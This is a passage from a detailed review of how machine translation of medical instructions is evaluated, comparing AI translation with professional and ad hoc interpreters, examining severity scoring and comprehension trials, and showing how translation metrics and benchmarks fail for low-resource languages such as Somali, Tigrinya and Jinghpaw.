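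The researchers should give every clinician the same list of errors, so that a missed error isn't mistaken for a disagreement about severity. Half the clinicians could also be shown the patient's chart. If agreement rose sharply in that group, much of the apparent disagreement would have come from clinicians imagining different patients. The list needs plenty of omissions, which are scarce in the best existing data, and enough serious errors for kappa to be informative. The researchers should also show some of the same translations to patients and ask what they intend to do, because patients may misunderstand sentences that doctors agree are harmless.

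A study could test court-style scoring by having one group of bilingual raters mark preselected units while another group rates the same translations on an ordinary severity scale. The better method would more consistently identify the sheets that patients misunderstood, including those with added content that no preselected unit covered.

Testing whether one scale fits every setting would require judges from several fields. Researchers could take 50 basic errors, such as a date off by one, a lost "not" or a softened insult, and place each one in a discharge sheet, a police interview, an asylum statement and a flood warning. Doctors, lawyers, asylum officials and emergency planners would then grade the versions from their own field. If the errors came out in roughly the same order everywhere, one scale with different pass marks would be enough. If doctors ranked the softened insult near the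 bottom and lawyers ranked it near the top, changing the pass marks could not fix the mismatch, and each field would need its own scale.

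## How machine translation compares with the human alternatives

Suppose judges using an agreed severity scale find serious errors in 7% of machine-translated passages. Whether a hospital should accept that rate depends on what its patients would get instead. Professional translators make serious errors too, a bilingual relative may make more, and an information sheet left in English is no use to a patient who can't read it.

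Nearly all direct comparisons are between machine translation and professionals. Most concern written text, as Kokorelias, Metersky and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond translation*.

### Discharge instructions in four languages

Martos and colleagues took 34 sets of instructions, with a median length of 243 words, that Seattle Children's Hospital had given to families. A professional vendor and Microsoft's Azure AI Translator each translated them into Spanish, Simplified Chinese, Vietnamese and Somali. Because Azure is a dedicated neural translation model, the results don't show how well a large language model would have done.

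The hospital first tried to improve the program by feeding it documents that professionals had already translated: 1,917 in Spanish, 433 in Vietnamese and 216 in Chinese. Bilingual staff preferred the adapted version only in Vietnamese, so the trial used the standard version for the other languages. (The vendor didn't offer the option for Somali.)

Other professional translators, two per language, scored the 148 sections without knowing where each translation came from. The same person scored both versions of each instruction. An error counted as "clinically impactful" if its severity score was 1, 2 or 3, meaning it would probably harm the patient, impair care or delay care. When a translator was unsure, two pediatricians decided.

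| | Spanish | Chinese | Vietnamese | Somali |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fluency, machine | 3.82 | 3.02 | 3.01 | 2.08 |
| Fluency, professional | 4.20 | 3.91 | 3.70 | 3.79 |
| Adequacy, machine | 4.61 | 4.23 | 3.82 | 2.59 |
| Adequacy, professional | 4.70 | 4.72 | 4.36 | 4.45 |
| Sections with an impactful error, machine | 7% | 52% | 41% | 92% |
| Sections with an impactful error, professional | 7% | 20% | 14% | 13% |
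| Whole instructions with one, machine | 24% | 88% | 82% | 97% |
| Whole instructions with one, professional | 12% | 59% | 38% | 32% |

In Spanish, the machine and the professionals each made impactful errors in ten sections, but the machine's errors were spread over eight sets of instructions and the professionals' over only four. The number of affected sets matters more to families, because each family takes home a whole set. That difference was not statistically significant (P = 0.22), though a trial with 34 sets could easily miss a real doubling of the risk.

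Martos and colleagues also tested for non-inferiority, which means that one option is worse than another by less than a margin set in advance. Their margin was 0.2 points on the five-point scale. The Spanish machine translations passed on adequacy and severity but failed on fluency. They narrowly failed on meaning because the confidence interval for the difference ended exactly at 0.20. In the other three languages, machine translation was inferior on every measure.

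More than half of the professionally translated Chinese instructions contained an error that another professional considered clinically impactful. Either the vendor's work was poor or the graders were strict, and strict graders would have inflated the machine's error rate as well. The difference between the machine and professional error rates within a language is therefore more trustworthy than either rate alone. That difference could still be somewhat too large, because graders may have recognised the machine's style and marked it down.

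### Whether fluency predicts serious errors

Across the four languages, the machine's share of sections with impactful errors falls as its average fluency rises, and the relationship is almost perfectly linear (correlation −0.99). At first sight, a hospital could therefore use average fluency to predict serious errors and skip the expensive work of grading severity.

That figure comes from only four points, and nearly all of it is due to the two extremes, Spanish and Somali. The machine translations into Chinese and Vietnamese were equally fluent, yet 52% of the Chinese sections had an impactful error, compared with 41% of the Vietnamese. Ranking the two by adequacy would have put them in the wrong order, because the Chinese translations scored higher. Few people who saw an average adequacy of 4.23 out of 5 would guess that half the sections contained an error that could affect care.

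The professional translations don't fit the line either. The Spanish ones were clearly more fluent than the machine's but had just as many impactful errors. The Chinese ones were slightly more fluent than the machine's Spanish translations (3.91 against 3.82) but had nearly three times the rate of impactful errors. Different people graded each language, so some of these differences may come from the graders, but that is equally a reason to distrust the −0.99.

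Low fluency is still a useful warning. A hospital could have rejected the Somali translations for their fluency score of 2.08 without counting errors. High fluency is much weaker evidence of safety, and these averages don't show whether the fluent sections within a language were the safe ones. Martos and colleagues' section-by-section scores could be used to check this directly.

### A phone app against trained interpreters

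In *Google Translate Voice App vs. Qualified Interpreters*, Feinberg, Lee-Laminack and colleagues (2026) tested translation of speech rather than writing. They took 14 passages of doctors' speech, averaging 78.5 words each, from recorded clinic visits. The app and trained interpreters translated every passage into Spanish, Vietnamese, Amharic, Arabic, Burmese and Swahili, producing 84 translations each. The interpreters had completed a four-week course, but none held national certification.

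Professional translators who had not seen the original then translated everything back into English. Two researchers compared the results with what the doctor had said, and a clinician judged whether the errors they found were medically meaningful. The app made medically meaningful errors in 28 of its 84 passages (33.3%), and the interpreters in 4 of theirs (4.8%). In one case, "every morning even if you don't have a headache" came back as "if you don't have a headache every morning".

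Three of the interpreters' four clinical errors were in Amharic, where the interpreter made clinical errors in 3 of 14 passages and the app in 4. Across the 70 passages in the other five languages, the interpreters made one clinical error and the app made 24. A patient's safety can therefore depend a good deal on which interpreter they get.

Back-translation let one English-speaking clinician judge translations in six languages, but it can add or hide errors. Both the machine and human translations were back-translated, so this probably affects the two percentages more than the ranking.

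The audio also differed, because an investigator read the passages aloud to the app while the interpreters worked from the original clinic recordings. This probably helped the app by sparing it mumbled or distant speech. Working from recordings also meant that the interpreters could not ask anyone when something was unclear. One researcher seems to have coded the app's passages and the other the interpreters', and a stricter coder would have sent more errors to the clinician.

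The paper reports two different values for its main test. McNemar's test compares the number of passages that only the app got wrong (b) with the number that only the interpreter got wrong (c):

statistic = (b − c)² / (b + c)

With 28 clinical errors against 4, b − c is 24, so the statistic cannot exceed 24. The abstract's value of 45.07 is therefore impossible, but the 24.00 in the results section fits. The abstract's value for linguistic errors, 19.78, has the same problem, while the results section gives a plausible 7.12. The correct figures still favour the interpreters. But the 84 comparisons reuse the same 14 passages, so they provide less independent evidence than the test assumes.

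The table of errors also lists eight clinical errors but only four linguistic ones for the app in Burmese, which is odd because the clinician reviewed only passages that the researchers had already marked as partly or totally wrong. Perhaps the linguistic column counts only the totally wrong passages. If so, some passages marked as partly wrong had clinical errors, which is a good reason to have a clinician check the minor errors too.

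### Averages near the top of the scale

In *Evaluating LingualAI*, a specialised app scored slightly below certified interpreters for adequacy, averaging 4.70 out of 5 compared with their 4.82. The test used 33 scripted lines in English and Spanish from ear, nose and throat consultations.

The researchers set a non-inferiority margin of 0.30 points. The app passed on adequacy, terminology and completeness but failed on the other nine qualities, including clarity, where it scored 0.50 points lower than the interpreters. On completeness, the app was significantly worse than the interpreters but still non-inferior, because non-inferior only means that it was not worse by more than the margin.

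An average of 4.70 can hide failures, just as the averages for the discharge sheets did. If 140 of 200 lines score 5 and 60 score 4, every line is at least good. If 185 score 5 and 15 score 1, the average is the same, but 15 lines have failed completely. The margin has the same weakness. Since 4 points separate the best score from the worst, a gap of 0.30 is the same as

0.30 / 4 = 7.5%

of lines dropping from perfect to useless. The app would need a somewhat smaller gap to pass, because the whole confidence interval has to stay below the margin. Its actual gap in adequacy, 0.13, could come from six such lines in 200 or from 26 lines that each lost a single point.

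Clinicians must have rated some lines 3 or lower for adequacy. All the adequacy ratings together averaged 4.76 with a standard deviation of 0.67, but if clinicians had given only 4s and 5s with the same average, the standard deviation would have been about 0.43. We can't tell from the averages whether the low-scoring lines were the app's or the interpreters', or whether they could have hurt anyone.

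The test may have further diluted the effect of the bad lines. It used 38 pairs of scores. Eight clinicians rated the first scenario, seven the second and four the third, which makes 19 sets of ratings, or 38 when split by direction of translation. Each score in a pair therefore seems to be an average over five or six lines, and averaging would have removed most of one dangerous line's influence before the scores were compared.

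The researchers' review of the LingualAI recordings found mostly unnatural pauses and a flat voice, and they recommend the app only alongside interpreters. None of this evidence shows that the app is dangerous, but a hospital that wants to know how often it gets a dose wrong needs a count of those errors.

### Newer models and missing comparisons

Large language models have done well on written Spanish. In *Evaluating Spanish Translations of Emergency Department Discharge Instructions*, two physicians and two medical interpreters reviewed 100 real instructions that Claude Sonnet 3.5 had translated. Completeness and severity both averaged 5.0 out of 5. Only one translation scored 3 or lower, for rendering "concussion" as "conmoción cerebral". On review, the team accepted the term as a regional variant.

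Reviewers found none of the Claude translations they checked unacceptable, whereas the neural model in Seattle made impactful errors in 24% of its Spanish instructions. The difference could be due to a better model, more lenient reviewers, or easier texts. The study could have helped settle this by having the same reviewers score professional translations mixed in with Claude's, but it included none.

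Wu and colleagues also left out human translations when they compared three tools on four emergency department instructions in Albanian, Brazilian Portuguese and Vietnamese. ChatGPT-4 averaged 3.79 out of 5, Microsoft Copilot 3.60 and Google Translate 3.50. Translators saw potential harm in three of the 12 sheets translated by Copilot, three of Google Translate's 12 and none of ChatGPT-4's. With only 12 sheets per tool, that difference could easily be chance. Still, a hospital would want to know about Copilot's three sheets, and it could not have learned of them from the 0.19-point difference between Copilot's average and ChatGPT-4's.

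Kong, Fernandez and colleagues report in *Evaluation of the accuracy and safety of machine translation* that ChatGPT-4 and Google Translate each translated at least 90% of sentences accurately into Spanish and Chinese, but did less well in Russian. At 90% accuracy per sentence, only 35% of ten-sentence sheets would be free of errors if errors fell at random (0.9¹⁰). Most inaccurate sentences are not dangerous, though. Even in Russian, according to Kokorelias and colleagues, at most 6% of the instruction sets had a potentially harmful error.

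HealthDay's *Machine Translations Similar to Professionals for Spanish, Portuguese Discharge Instructions* (2024) describes a study in which ChatGPT and Google Translate received ratings similar to those of professional translators in Spanish and Portuguese, but well below them in Haitian Creole.

Translation quality can vary greatly between programs. Chao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Evaluation of ChatGPT, Google Translate, and UD Talk for Chinese-to-Japanese Translation*, had eight medical interpreters score translations of talk from 20 heart and lung consultations in Taiwan. On a scale from 0 to 5, the median score was 5 for GPT-4o and 2 for Google Translate. The gap is probably smaller in ordinary use, because an investigator chose the 40 exchanges to be scored and excluded any that all the programs had translated identically. GPT-4o also received a prompt saying who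 was speaking and in what kind of clinic. Even so, results for Google Translate, including those in the phone app study, shouldn't be taken as representative of machine translation in general.

*Multi-Method Validation of Large Language Model Medical Translation* (Anyaegbuna, Perez Guerrero and colleagues, 2026) tested the most recent models in this group. GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and Kimi K2 translated 22 cancer leaflets and vaccine information sheets into eight languages. The researchers translated the results back into English and measured their similarity to the original with LaBSE, the program that gave 0.79 to a Spanish translation with a whole sentence missing. The models averaged between 0.92 and 0.99.

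Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.987, compared with 0.92 to 0.94 for professional translations of the same documents, but this doesn't make it the better translator. The score favors literal translations, which tend to return to the original wording more easily when translated back than free translations that read well. The researchers didn't count harmful errors, so their results show that these models preserve the general meaning but provide little evidence about whether they omit critical details such as a dose.

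### Similar totals, different mistakes

Weighting errors by severity doesn't make a human and a machine fully comparable either. *Machine interpreting competitiveness* compared five commercial systems with 14 professional interpreters and 12 advanced students, all interpreting simultaneously from English into Chinese. They interpreted a prepared speech by a British prime minister and an unscripted interview with a technology executive, neither of which was medical. Two experienced interpreters counted each major error as 1 and each minor error as 0.2.

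The best system beat 22 of the 26 people on one half of the prepared speech and 21 on the other. On the two halves of the interview, it beat only 3 and 6. The table shows one half of each, comparing the machines with the eight best people on the speech and with the people whose totals were closest to the machines' on the interview.

| | Speech: best system | Speech: eight best people | Interview: three best systems | Interview: four nearest people |
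|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted total | 7.0 | 6.0 | 15.0 | 14.6 |
| Major errors of meaning | 4 | 1.2 | 11.0 | 5.8 |
| Major omissions | 1 | 1.5 | 0.3 | 5.5 |
| Minor omissions | 0 | 5.9 | 0.7 | 10.5 |

The human interpreters left things out, whereas the machine translation systems changed the meaning. For example, when the interviewee said "thank you for having me" and the host replied "Not at all", one system merged the two and thanked the host for not having him attend in person. A medical consultation is more like the interview than the speech, since people interrupt each other and correct themselves. However, a medical interpreter can usually stop and ask for clarification, and *Bridging the Usability Gap* notes that current systems can't.

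A patient who never hears about a side effect may ask about it later, but one who hears the wrong dose has no reason to question it. A person and a machine with the same weighted error total may therefore expose patients to different risks. This is an inference from the types of error, since the study did not test listeners.

### The professional standard or the realistic alternative

People who want to hold machines to the professional standard have a strong argument based on patients' rights. Patients who don't speak English are entitled to understand their care, and the shortage of translators is a choice that hospitals and governments can change. If regulators only require machine translation to be better than nothing, that shortage may become permanent. According to *Evaluating LingualAI*, the app also costs far less than a telephone or video interpreter, at 3 to 4 cents for ten minutes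 of conversation instead of $6.90 to $10.60. At those prices, a hospital that buys such an app for emergencies will soon be tempted to use it for everything.

Those who prefer to compare machine translation with the realistic alternative reply that cost and delay usually rule out a professional translation. Clinicians often do without interpreters for similar reasons, according to *Using Voice-to-Voice Machine Translation to Overcome Language Barriers in Clinical Communication*. A hospital does not protect patients by rejecting a program as worse than a professional if it then gives them an English sheet.

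Each argument is right about some patients. If only 8% of patients who prefer another language receive instructions in it, as in the study that Wu and colleagues cite, a machine translation program could help the other 92%. But if the hospital then cancelled its contract for professional translation, the 8% would be worse off. An evaluation should therefore record what each patient would have received without the program, and check later whether the hospital has begun using fewer professional translators.

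A bad translation can also be worse than none. Someone holding an English sheet knows that they can't read it and may ask a neighbour or a pharmacist, while someone holding a fluent translation will probably trust it. A patient who can't read English learns no less about ibuprofen from System A's sheet than from the English one, unless having a translation stops them from asking someone to read the original. A wrong instruction, however, does harm whether the alternative is a human translation or no translation. One Seattle translation told parents to check that the "test tube", not the feeding tube, was in the right place.

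For this reason, a hospital should be wary of machine translation into Somali even if its only alternative is English. Impactful errors appeared in 92% of sections, so the program could easily do more harm than a short telephone call with an interpreter. The Spanish results support using machine translation, at least when a family would otherwise leave with nothing they can read. Printing the English beside the translation would let a bilingual relative or pharmacist catch some of the errors.

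Relatives are also the alternative that researchers know least about. No published study appears to test a machine directly against ad hoc interpreters on the same material. Kokorelias and colleagues write that any language assistance improves understanding compared with ad hoc efforts, citing Martos and colleagues, but their Seattle trial compared only machine and professional translations.

Comparing published percentages from different studies does little to fill the gap. Kwan and colleagues list a study in which 22% of ad hoc interpreters' errors had potential clinical consequences. The 33.3% figure for Google Translate's voice mode can't be compared with this because it is a share of passages, not errors. Comparing both with professional interpreters works little better. The app in Feinberg and colleagues' study got seven times as many passages clinically wrong as the trained interpreters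 did, and the ad hoc interpreters in the 2015 California study made roughly four to six times as many serious errors per visit as professionals. However, the languages, thresholds and tasks all differed, and both ratios are based on only a few professional errors.

Researchers could easily run a direct comparison by giving the same scripted consultations to an app, bilingual relatives and professional interpreters, then having clinicians grade the errors without knowing which group produced them. The relatives should include adult children who speak both languages well and others who don't, because the term "ad hoc interpreter" covers both. A scripted test can't capture the fact that a relative may know the patient's medicines or have reasons to soften bad news.

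Some hospitals set translation standards according to risk. *AI and Language Access in Health Care* (Haynes, 2026) includes a case study of Children's Hospital Los Angeles, which separates "critical" from "non-critical" translation. Kokorelias and colleagues propose three levels, in which machines could handle appointment notices with basic checks and routine discharge instructions with verification by staff, while consent discussions and complex diagnoses would need a professional interpreter. Sorting by document type is practical but crude, because a routine discharge sheet falls in the middle level even if it contains the warning about ibuprofen and blood thinners.

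### Testing what patients understand

Another way to compare translations is to test whether patients understand them equally well. Slator's *Why Medical AI Translation Validation Should be Different* describes a proposal to do this, published in February 2026 by a Stanford group that includes Anyaegbuna. The proposal would require evidence that patients who read a program's translations understand their instructions no worse, within a margin, than patients who read certified human translations. The group argues that a linguistically perfect translation can still fail if its vocabulary is too hard for the patient.

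The amount of testing would depend on the risk. Well-studied combinations, such as GPT-4o for Spanish, would mainly need continued monitoring. New or dangerous uses, and languages with little digital text, would need an independent study before any patient relied on the program, with stricter thresholds where an error could kill. Researchers would register every study in a public database so that vendors couldn't publish only the good results.

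Sørensen, Gram-Hanssen and colleagues (2025) provide a small precedent in *Comparing ChatGPT-4 and Human Translation of an Outcome Questionnaire*. Twenty Danish hernia patients rated a ChatGPT-4 translation and a human translation of a questionnaire from 1 to 5 for readability and comprehensibility, without knowing which was which. The Stanford proposal calls for a harder test, because a patient can find a sheet perfectly clear and still get the dose wrong.

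Researchers have to mark patients' answers against the English original to catch translation errors, because a patient can understand a mistranslated instruction correctly and still repeat the wrong dose.

A comprehension test also needs a margin, and averaging across questions would repeat the problem with LingualAI's scores. If 900 of 1,000 patients who read a professional translation know to avoid ibuprofen, a margin of five percentage points would accept a program whose translation leaves only 850 knowing it. Another 50 patients not knowing the answer might be tolerable for a question about parking, but hardly for this one. Each instruction that is dangerous to misunderstand needs its own margin, or at least its own reported result.

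Requiring only non-inferiority to professional translators could also set too low a standard. If a doctor's instructions are so convoluted that only half of patients understand even an excellent translation, a program can pass by matching that rate. The trial should therefore also require a minimum level of understanding. It should include English speakers reading the original to show how much of the confusion comes from the doctor's writing.

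The same trial could settle much of the argument over baselines if it had a third group of patients who received the English sheet and whatever help they could find at home. Researchers could then compare the machine group with the professional group to see what patients lose when a program replaces a translator, and with the English group to see what they gain when there was no translator. For safety, an interpreter should go over the instructions with all patients as soon as they have answered the questions. The trial would also need many different discharge sheets, since a thousand patients reading one translation would reveal only its errors.

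## Whether results carry over to languages with little data

A hospital would learn very little about Somali from a comprehension trial in Spanish. In Seattle, the same program made impactful errors in 7% of Spanish sections and 92% of Somali ones. Machine translation is usually worse in low-resource languages. The benchmarks, metrics and judges used to evaluate it are usually poorer too, which can hide how much worse the translations are.

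### How the gaps arise

The translation gap comes mostly from a shortage of text. In *M-GATE*, Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený (2026) tested more than 50 language models on translation into 29 languages. Quality correlated strongly (0.86) with the logarithm of each language's share of Common Crawl, a huge public collection of web pages. English makes up 41% of those pages, Tigrinya about 0.001% and Fijian about 0.0001%.

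The way models split words adds to the problem. A model reads and writes fragments from a fixed vocabulary, which developers build mainly from well-resourced languages, so words in other languages break into many short pieces that mean little on their own. For their 1,600-language system, Alastruey and colleagues enlarged the vocabulary to 256,000 fragments and changed how the model divides neglected scripts. They also found that models can often interpret a low-resource language that they can't write. This is a problem for hospitals, which mostly need translations into their patients' languages.

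In *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss*, Skorobogat, Prabhu and Bethge (2026) translated 200 English passages through chains of four languages and back into English, and an LLM judge compared the results with the originals. With Gemini 3 Flash, the best model tested, 97% of passages passed in chains of well-resourced languages and 59% in chains that included low-resource ones such as Hausa and Guarani. With the next best model, 32% passed in the low-resource chains. The pass rate for a single translation would be higher, because each passage was translated five times. If each translation had an independent 90% chance of keeping a passage acceptable, 59% would pass after all five.

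Translation quality is harder to measure for languages with little data, partly because developers train metrics on human ratings, which are plentiful for German and Chinese but scarce for most African languages. Few people fluent in both languages are available to annotate translations, and reference translations may not exist.

### Amharic and Tigrinya in medicine

Both gaps appear in *Viability of Machine Translation for Healthcare in Low-Resourced Languages* (Nigatu, Mehandru and colleagues, 2025). The researchers used Google Translate to translate 500 English sentences into each of two languages of the Horn of Africa, Amharic and Tigrinya. Half the sentences came from World Health Organization documents and half from a Boston hospital's discharge summaries. Native speakers rated the translations for adequacy and clinical risk, and a physician who speaks both languages checked the ratings.

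Across Amharic and Tigrinya, the translations of 46.6% of the discharge sentences and 38.5% of the general health sentences were inadequate. The program would probably do better on ordinary text, since the researchers favoured sentences with many medical terms and deliberately included some whose back-translation differed sharply from the original. Still, the errors are alarming. One Amharic translation told the patient to take 500 mg twice a day for seven days but left out the name of the medicine, amoxicillin. In Tigrinya, the program consistently translated "antibiotics" as "insecticide".

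The researchers could calculate BLEU only for the Amharic health information, because nothing else had reference translations. It scored 47.82 out of 100. This was the safer half of the Amharic material, with one life-threatening error. The discharge sentences were more dangerous but had no score, so anyone relying on BLEU would have assessed only the safer text.

Nigatu and colleagues also tried to improve the same program's translations by either paraphrasing the English first or translating through Arabic. Both methods reduced life-threatening errors but did not eliminate them, and the "insecticide" error remained with each.

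### Critical errors in the reference translations

FLORES+ is a widely used benchmark of English sentences with human translations in more than 200 languages. For many low-resource languages, it is one of the few tests available. For *Languages Still Left Behind*, one native speaker per language checked the first 50 translations in each of four languages.

| | Correct | With an omission | With a critical error | Plausible critical-error rate |
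|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asante Twi | 27 | 3 | 0 | 0–7% |
| Japanese | 34 | 2 | 4 | 3–19% |
| Jinghpaw | 1 | 20 | 13 | 16–40% |
| South Azerbaijani | 12 | 5 | 1 | 0–10% |

The last column is the 95% confidence interval for each count, treating the 50 sentences as a random sample. The intervals show how little can be concluded from 50 sentences, and they don't account for possible differences in how strict the annotators were.

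Jinghpaw, a language of northern Myanmar, had by far the worst results. In one English sentence, police ask protesters to move back onto the pavement and mention balancing traffic with the right to protest. The Jinghpaw reference translation reads as an instruction to move sideways and organize the houses that blocked the way. A correct translation of the English would lose points because it would not match this reference.

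The number of critical errors does not depend only on the amount of data. Japanese had four, while Asante Twi, which has much less data, had none. Some of the difficulty came from the English sentences. For example, Jinghpaw has no widely accepted word for a pit stop in motor racing, so even a good translator would struggle.

The same paper shows that FLORES+ can also favour the wrong system. Translating from English into Jinghpaw, a small Meta model scored 9.68 BLEU on FLORES+ and 13.05 on a set of everyday dialogues. After further training on Jinghpaw stories and dictionary examples, it scored 2.50 on FLORES+ and 21.75 on the dialogues. A developer who looked only at FLORES+ would have rejected the version that was better at conversation. The dialogue score may overstate the improvement, though, because the same linguist collected the dialogues and the training text, so their spelling and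 style probably match.

The paper's other experiment is less persuasive. Output containing only the names copied from the English sentences, padded with dummy words, had an average BLEU of 0.29. With that much padding, the score must be out of 100, so it is negligible.

### The same errors, different scores

Even with sound references, a score of 85 in one language may not mean the same as 85 in another. *XQ-MEval* tests this by giving translations in nine languages the same number of major errors. A language model inserted the errors in 102 FLORES translations per language, and native speakers rejected any that were not as intended. The researchers then combined up to five errors in a sentence and scored the resulting translations with nine metrics.

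With one major error per sentence, COMET gave French an average score of 86.5 and Sinhala, the main language of Sri Lanka, 92.5. Sinhala with two errors still scored 89.3, higher than French with one. XCOMET was biased in the opposite direction, giving Sinhala 69.7 with one error and German 74.0 with three.

Averaging over languages can then reverse a ranking. Suppose System C makes one major error per sentence in French and four in Sinhala, while System D makes three in French and one in Sinhala. The averages below use the scores from *XQ-MEval*.

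| | Errors, French | Errors, Sinhala | Average errors | COMET average | XCOMET average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System C | 1 | 4 | 2.5 | 84.7 | 54.5 |
| System D | 3 | 1 | 2 | 83.5 | 60.5 |

COMET ranks System C first, although it makes more errors overall and its Sinhala translations are very poor. This happens because COMET penalizes errors less in Sinhala than in French. Going from one error to five lowers the score by 12.9 points in Sinhala and 21.7 in French, so a developer who wants a higher average gains more by improving the French.

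*XQ-MEval* proposes putting each language on a common scale before averaging:

adjusted score = (score − language's mean) / language's standard deviation

The mean and standard deviation come from the translations with planted errors. For the nine languages combined, adjusting the scores this way raised COMET's agreement with the correct order of systems from 0.89 to 0.93, where 1 is perfect. The improvement is small, and the method requires translations of known quality in every language, which low-resource languages lack. It also treats the FLORES translations as flawless, including the Japanese ones. A Sinhala speaker could not tell from even a perfectly adjusted average which system to avoid.

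### Metrics for African languages

To address the shortage of ratings, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SSA-COMET*, collected more than 63,000 human ratings of adequacy for news translated into 13 African languages and trained a new version of COMET on them. The table shows how closely several evaluators' rankings of the translations matched human rankings (1 is perfect). The last column compares two human annotators on a separate sample of 300 translations.

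| | COMET-22 | chrF++ | SSA-COMET | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Two humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kikuyu | 0.26 | 0.60 | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| Hausa | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.48 |
| Wolof | 0.30 | 0.57 | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| Emakhuwa | 0.20 | 0.41 | 0.33 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
| Average of ten languages | 0.34 | 0.49 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.63 |

Ordinary COMET did worse than chrF++, a version of chrF that also counts words, much as it had trailed chrF at WMT in 2025. Training on ratings in the relevant languages made a large difference, but not for Emakhuwa, a language of Mozambique. Li and colleagues had no Emakhuwa ratings to train on, and the language model inside SSA-COMET had not been trained on Emakhuwa text.

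The comparison may overstate how well these metrics handle dangerous errors. To remove careless ratings, Li and colleagues discarded translations with human ratings in the bottom fifth and chrF scores in the top fifth, or the reverse. This could easily have excluded a translation that lost only the word "not", because it matches the reference almost perfectly but deserves a very low rating.

Agreement between annotators also varied a lot. For Zulu, the correlation between the two annotators' scores was only 0.11, too low for Li and colleagues to use the language as a test. This may be partly because the Zulu translations were generally good, so the annotators had little to disagree about except small differences.

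*AfriScience-MT* (2026), which covers the translation of scientific texts, already reports the new metric, SSA-COMET, alongside chrF. A large gap between a COMET score and a chrF score can reveal fluent text that departs from the original.

### Testing 1,600 languages

No team could collect 63,000 ratings for every language in Omnilingual MT, so Alastruey and colleagues used several tests of different breadth. The broadest used Bible passages, translated from English into 1,560 languages. BOUQuET, a benchmark the team wrote from scratch, covers 275 languages. Human ratings of translation quality cover 161 language directions, where English to Hausa and Hausa to English would count as two. Pairing 1,600 languages with English alone would give 3,200.

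The broadest test uses text from the Bible, which resembles a hospital discharge sheet less than the text in any other test does and contains no drug doses. Religious text also makes up a disproportionate share of the available training data in these languages, so systems probably perform better on this test than they would on other kinds of text.

The team's quality estimation program, BLASER 3, accepts source texts in more than 1,600 languages. Because this coverage is of source languages, it helps someone checking a translation from Tigrinya into English more than a hospital translating from English into Tigrinya. Most of the languages have no human ratings against which to check the program's scores. Even where the same translation had both human and metric scores, the two could differ over missing content, as they did over the dropped "man".

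A developer can reasonably use these tests to find out which languages a system can write at all. The tests can't show that the system is safe for medical use in 1,600 languages, and Alastruey and colleagues don't claim that it is.

### Judging a language that the model writes badly

An LLM judge only has to read a translation, and models read many languages better than they write them. A model that writes poor Tigrinya might therefore still detect that the name of a medicine is missing.

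Li and colleagues' results partly support this. On average, Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with the human ratings about as well as two humans agreed with each other, and it handled Emakhuwa better than the trained metrics did. However, its prompt contained five human-rated examples in the same language, and LLM judges did significantly worse without them, so the judge still depended on someone who knew the language.

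When Li and colleagues told the models to mark errors before giving a score, the correlation fell for all eight, from 0.63 to 0.59 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 0.51 to 0.34 for GPT-4o. Severity weighting depends on marked errors, so the drop is a serious drawback, although newer models may handle the task better.

In a study by Burkert and colleagues, linguists wrote sentences in 30 languages to test difficult points of grammar, and kept those that fooled at least two of five models. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, the best of more than 50 models scored only 0.36 at telling correct sentences from faulty ones. A low score is unsurprising because the sentences were chosen to be hard, but the models mostly erred by accepting faulty sentences, even in languages they could translate competently. If they are equally lenient about meaning, they will approve translations that should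 be held back.

The worst case is a judge model that shares the translation model's mistake. A model that has learned the wrong Tigrinya word for "antibiotics" may write the word for "insecticide" when it translates and interpret that word as "antibiotics" when it judges. A judge from another company helps only if it was trained on better text.

An LLM judge can therefore be useful for ranking systems in a low-resource language, at least with some human examples. The case for letting it approve a particular translation is much weaker. Before doing so, a hospital should test the judge on translations in that language with deliberate omissions.

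### Back-translation as a substitute

With back-translation, the judge only has to compare English with English and needs no reference. Burkert and colleagues had three small language models score such comparisons. On 300 of them, the models' average scores correlated at 0.78 with those of three professional annotators.

The two texts also tend to improve together. *Improving Low-Resource Machine Translation via Round-Trip Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes training a model only on how closely its back-translations matched the original text, and the outgoing translations improved in every language tested. The model could have learned to write nonsense that only it could decode, so the researchers checked fluency separately.

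Skorobogat and colleagues report a correlation of 0.94 between back-translation results and users' ratings of models. This figure comes from only six models and seven languages, including French and Chinese, and none of the languages is low-resource. They also tested idioms and other known problems for back-translation, and found that models ranked in much the same order as on their main test. Since both tests used back-translation, their agreement can't show that the intermediate translations were right.

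Burkert and colleagues' annotators didn't check the middle text either. Their agreement with the software shows that it compares two English sentences well, but not that a Tigrinya reader would have understood the translation.

*INVAR-Agri* (2026), a paper on finding discrepancies in farm machinery manuals, summarises the older evidence on back-translation. A bad translation of "tit for tat" became perfect English when it was translated back. Back-translation scores from measures that compare meaning matched human ratings well for whole systems but only weakly for single sentences. In one study of 52 users, back-translation made users more confident but did not improve their translations.

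Back-translation probably reveals some types of error better than others. If the program translates "antibiotics" as "insecticide" and has learned the same wrong pairing in both directions, the word comes back as "antibiotics" and the error is hidden. If the translation drops "amoxicillin", the program can't recover the name, so the omission should be visible in the English. The back-translation must be a separate request, as it was for Burkert and colleagues, or the program could copy the name from the original. But omitted content that is easy to guess, such as "with water" after "take one tablet", may well reappear.

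Back-translation into English can introduce its own errors, so for a low-resource language it is best used to decide which translations a bilingual reader should check first. The reader should also check some translations whose back-translations look perfect, because that is the only way to learn how often such translations contain errors.

### What to report for each language

An evaluation should report a separate result for each language, even if it also reports an overall average. The most useful figures are the number of critical errors and the number of segments checked, along with the definition of "critical", the range of error rates consistent with those counts, and the share of documents affected.

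The report should also say who judged the translations. For the Jinghpaw part of the FLORES+ audit, it would say that one native speaker with a background in education judged 13 of 50 sentences unfit for use (26%, plausible range 16% to 40%), and that agreement was not measured. Readers can then see that the problem is serious and that its exact size is uncertain. If an automatic metric was used instead, the report should state how well its scores matched human judgments in the same language and translation direction, or that nobody has checked.

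A results table should list untested languages and mark them as untested. Leaving them out makes the overall average appear to cover every language, and giving them scores from an unvalidated metric is worse.

### How to tell when the gaps have closed

Burkert and colleagues find that the gap between well-resourced and low-resource languages is narrowing with each new generation of models. They measured the gap using back-translation, so the narrowing could include improvements that a patient would not see.

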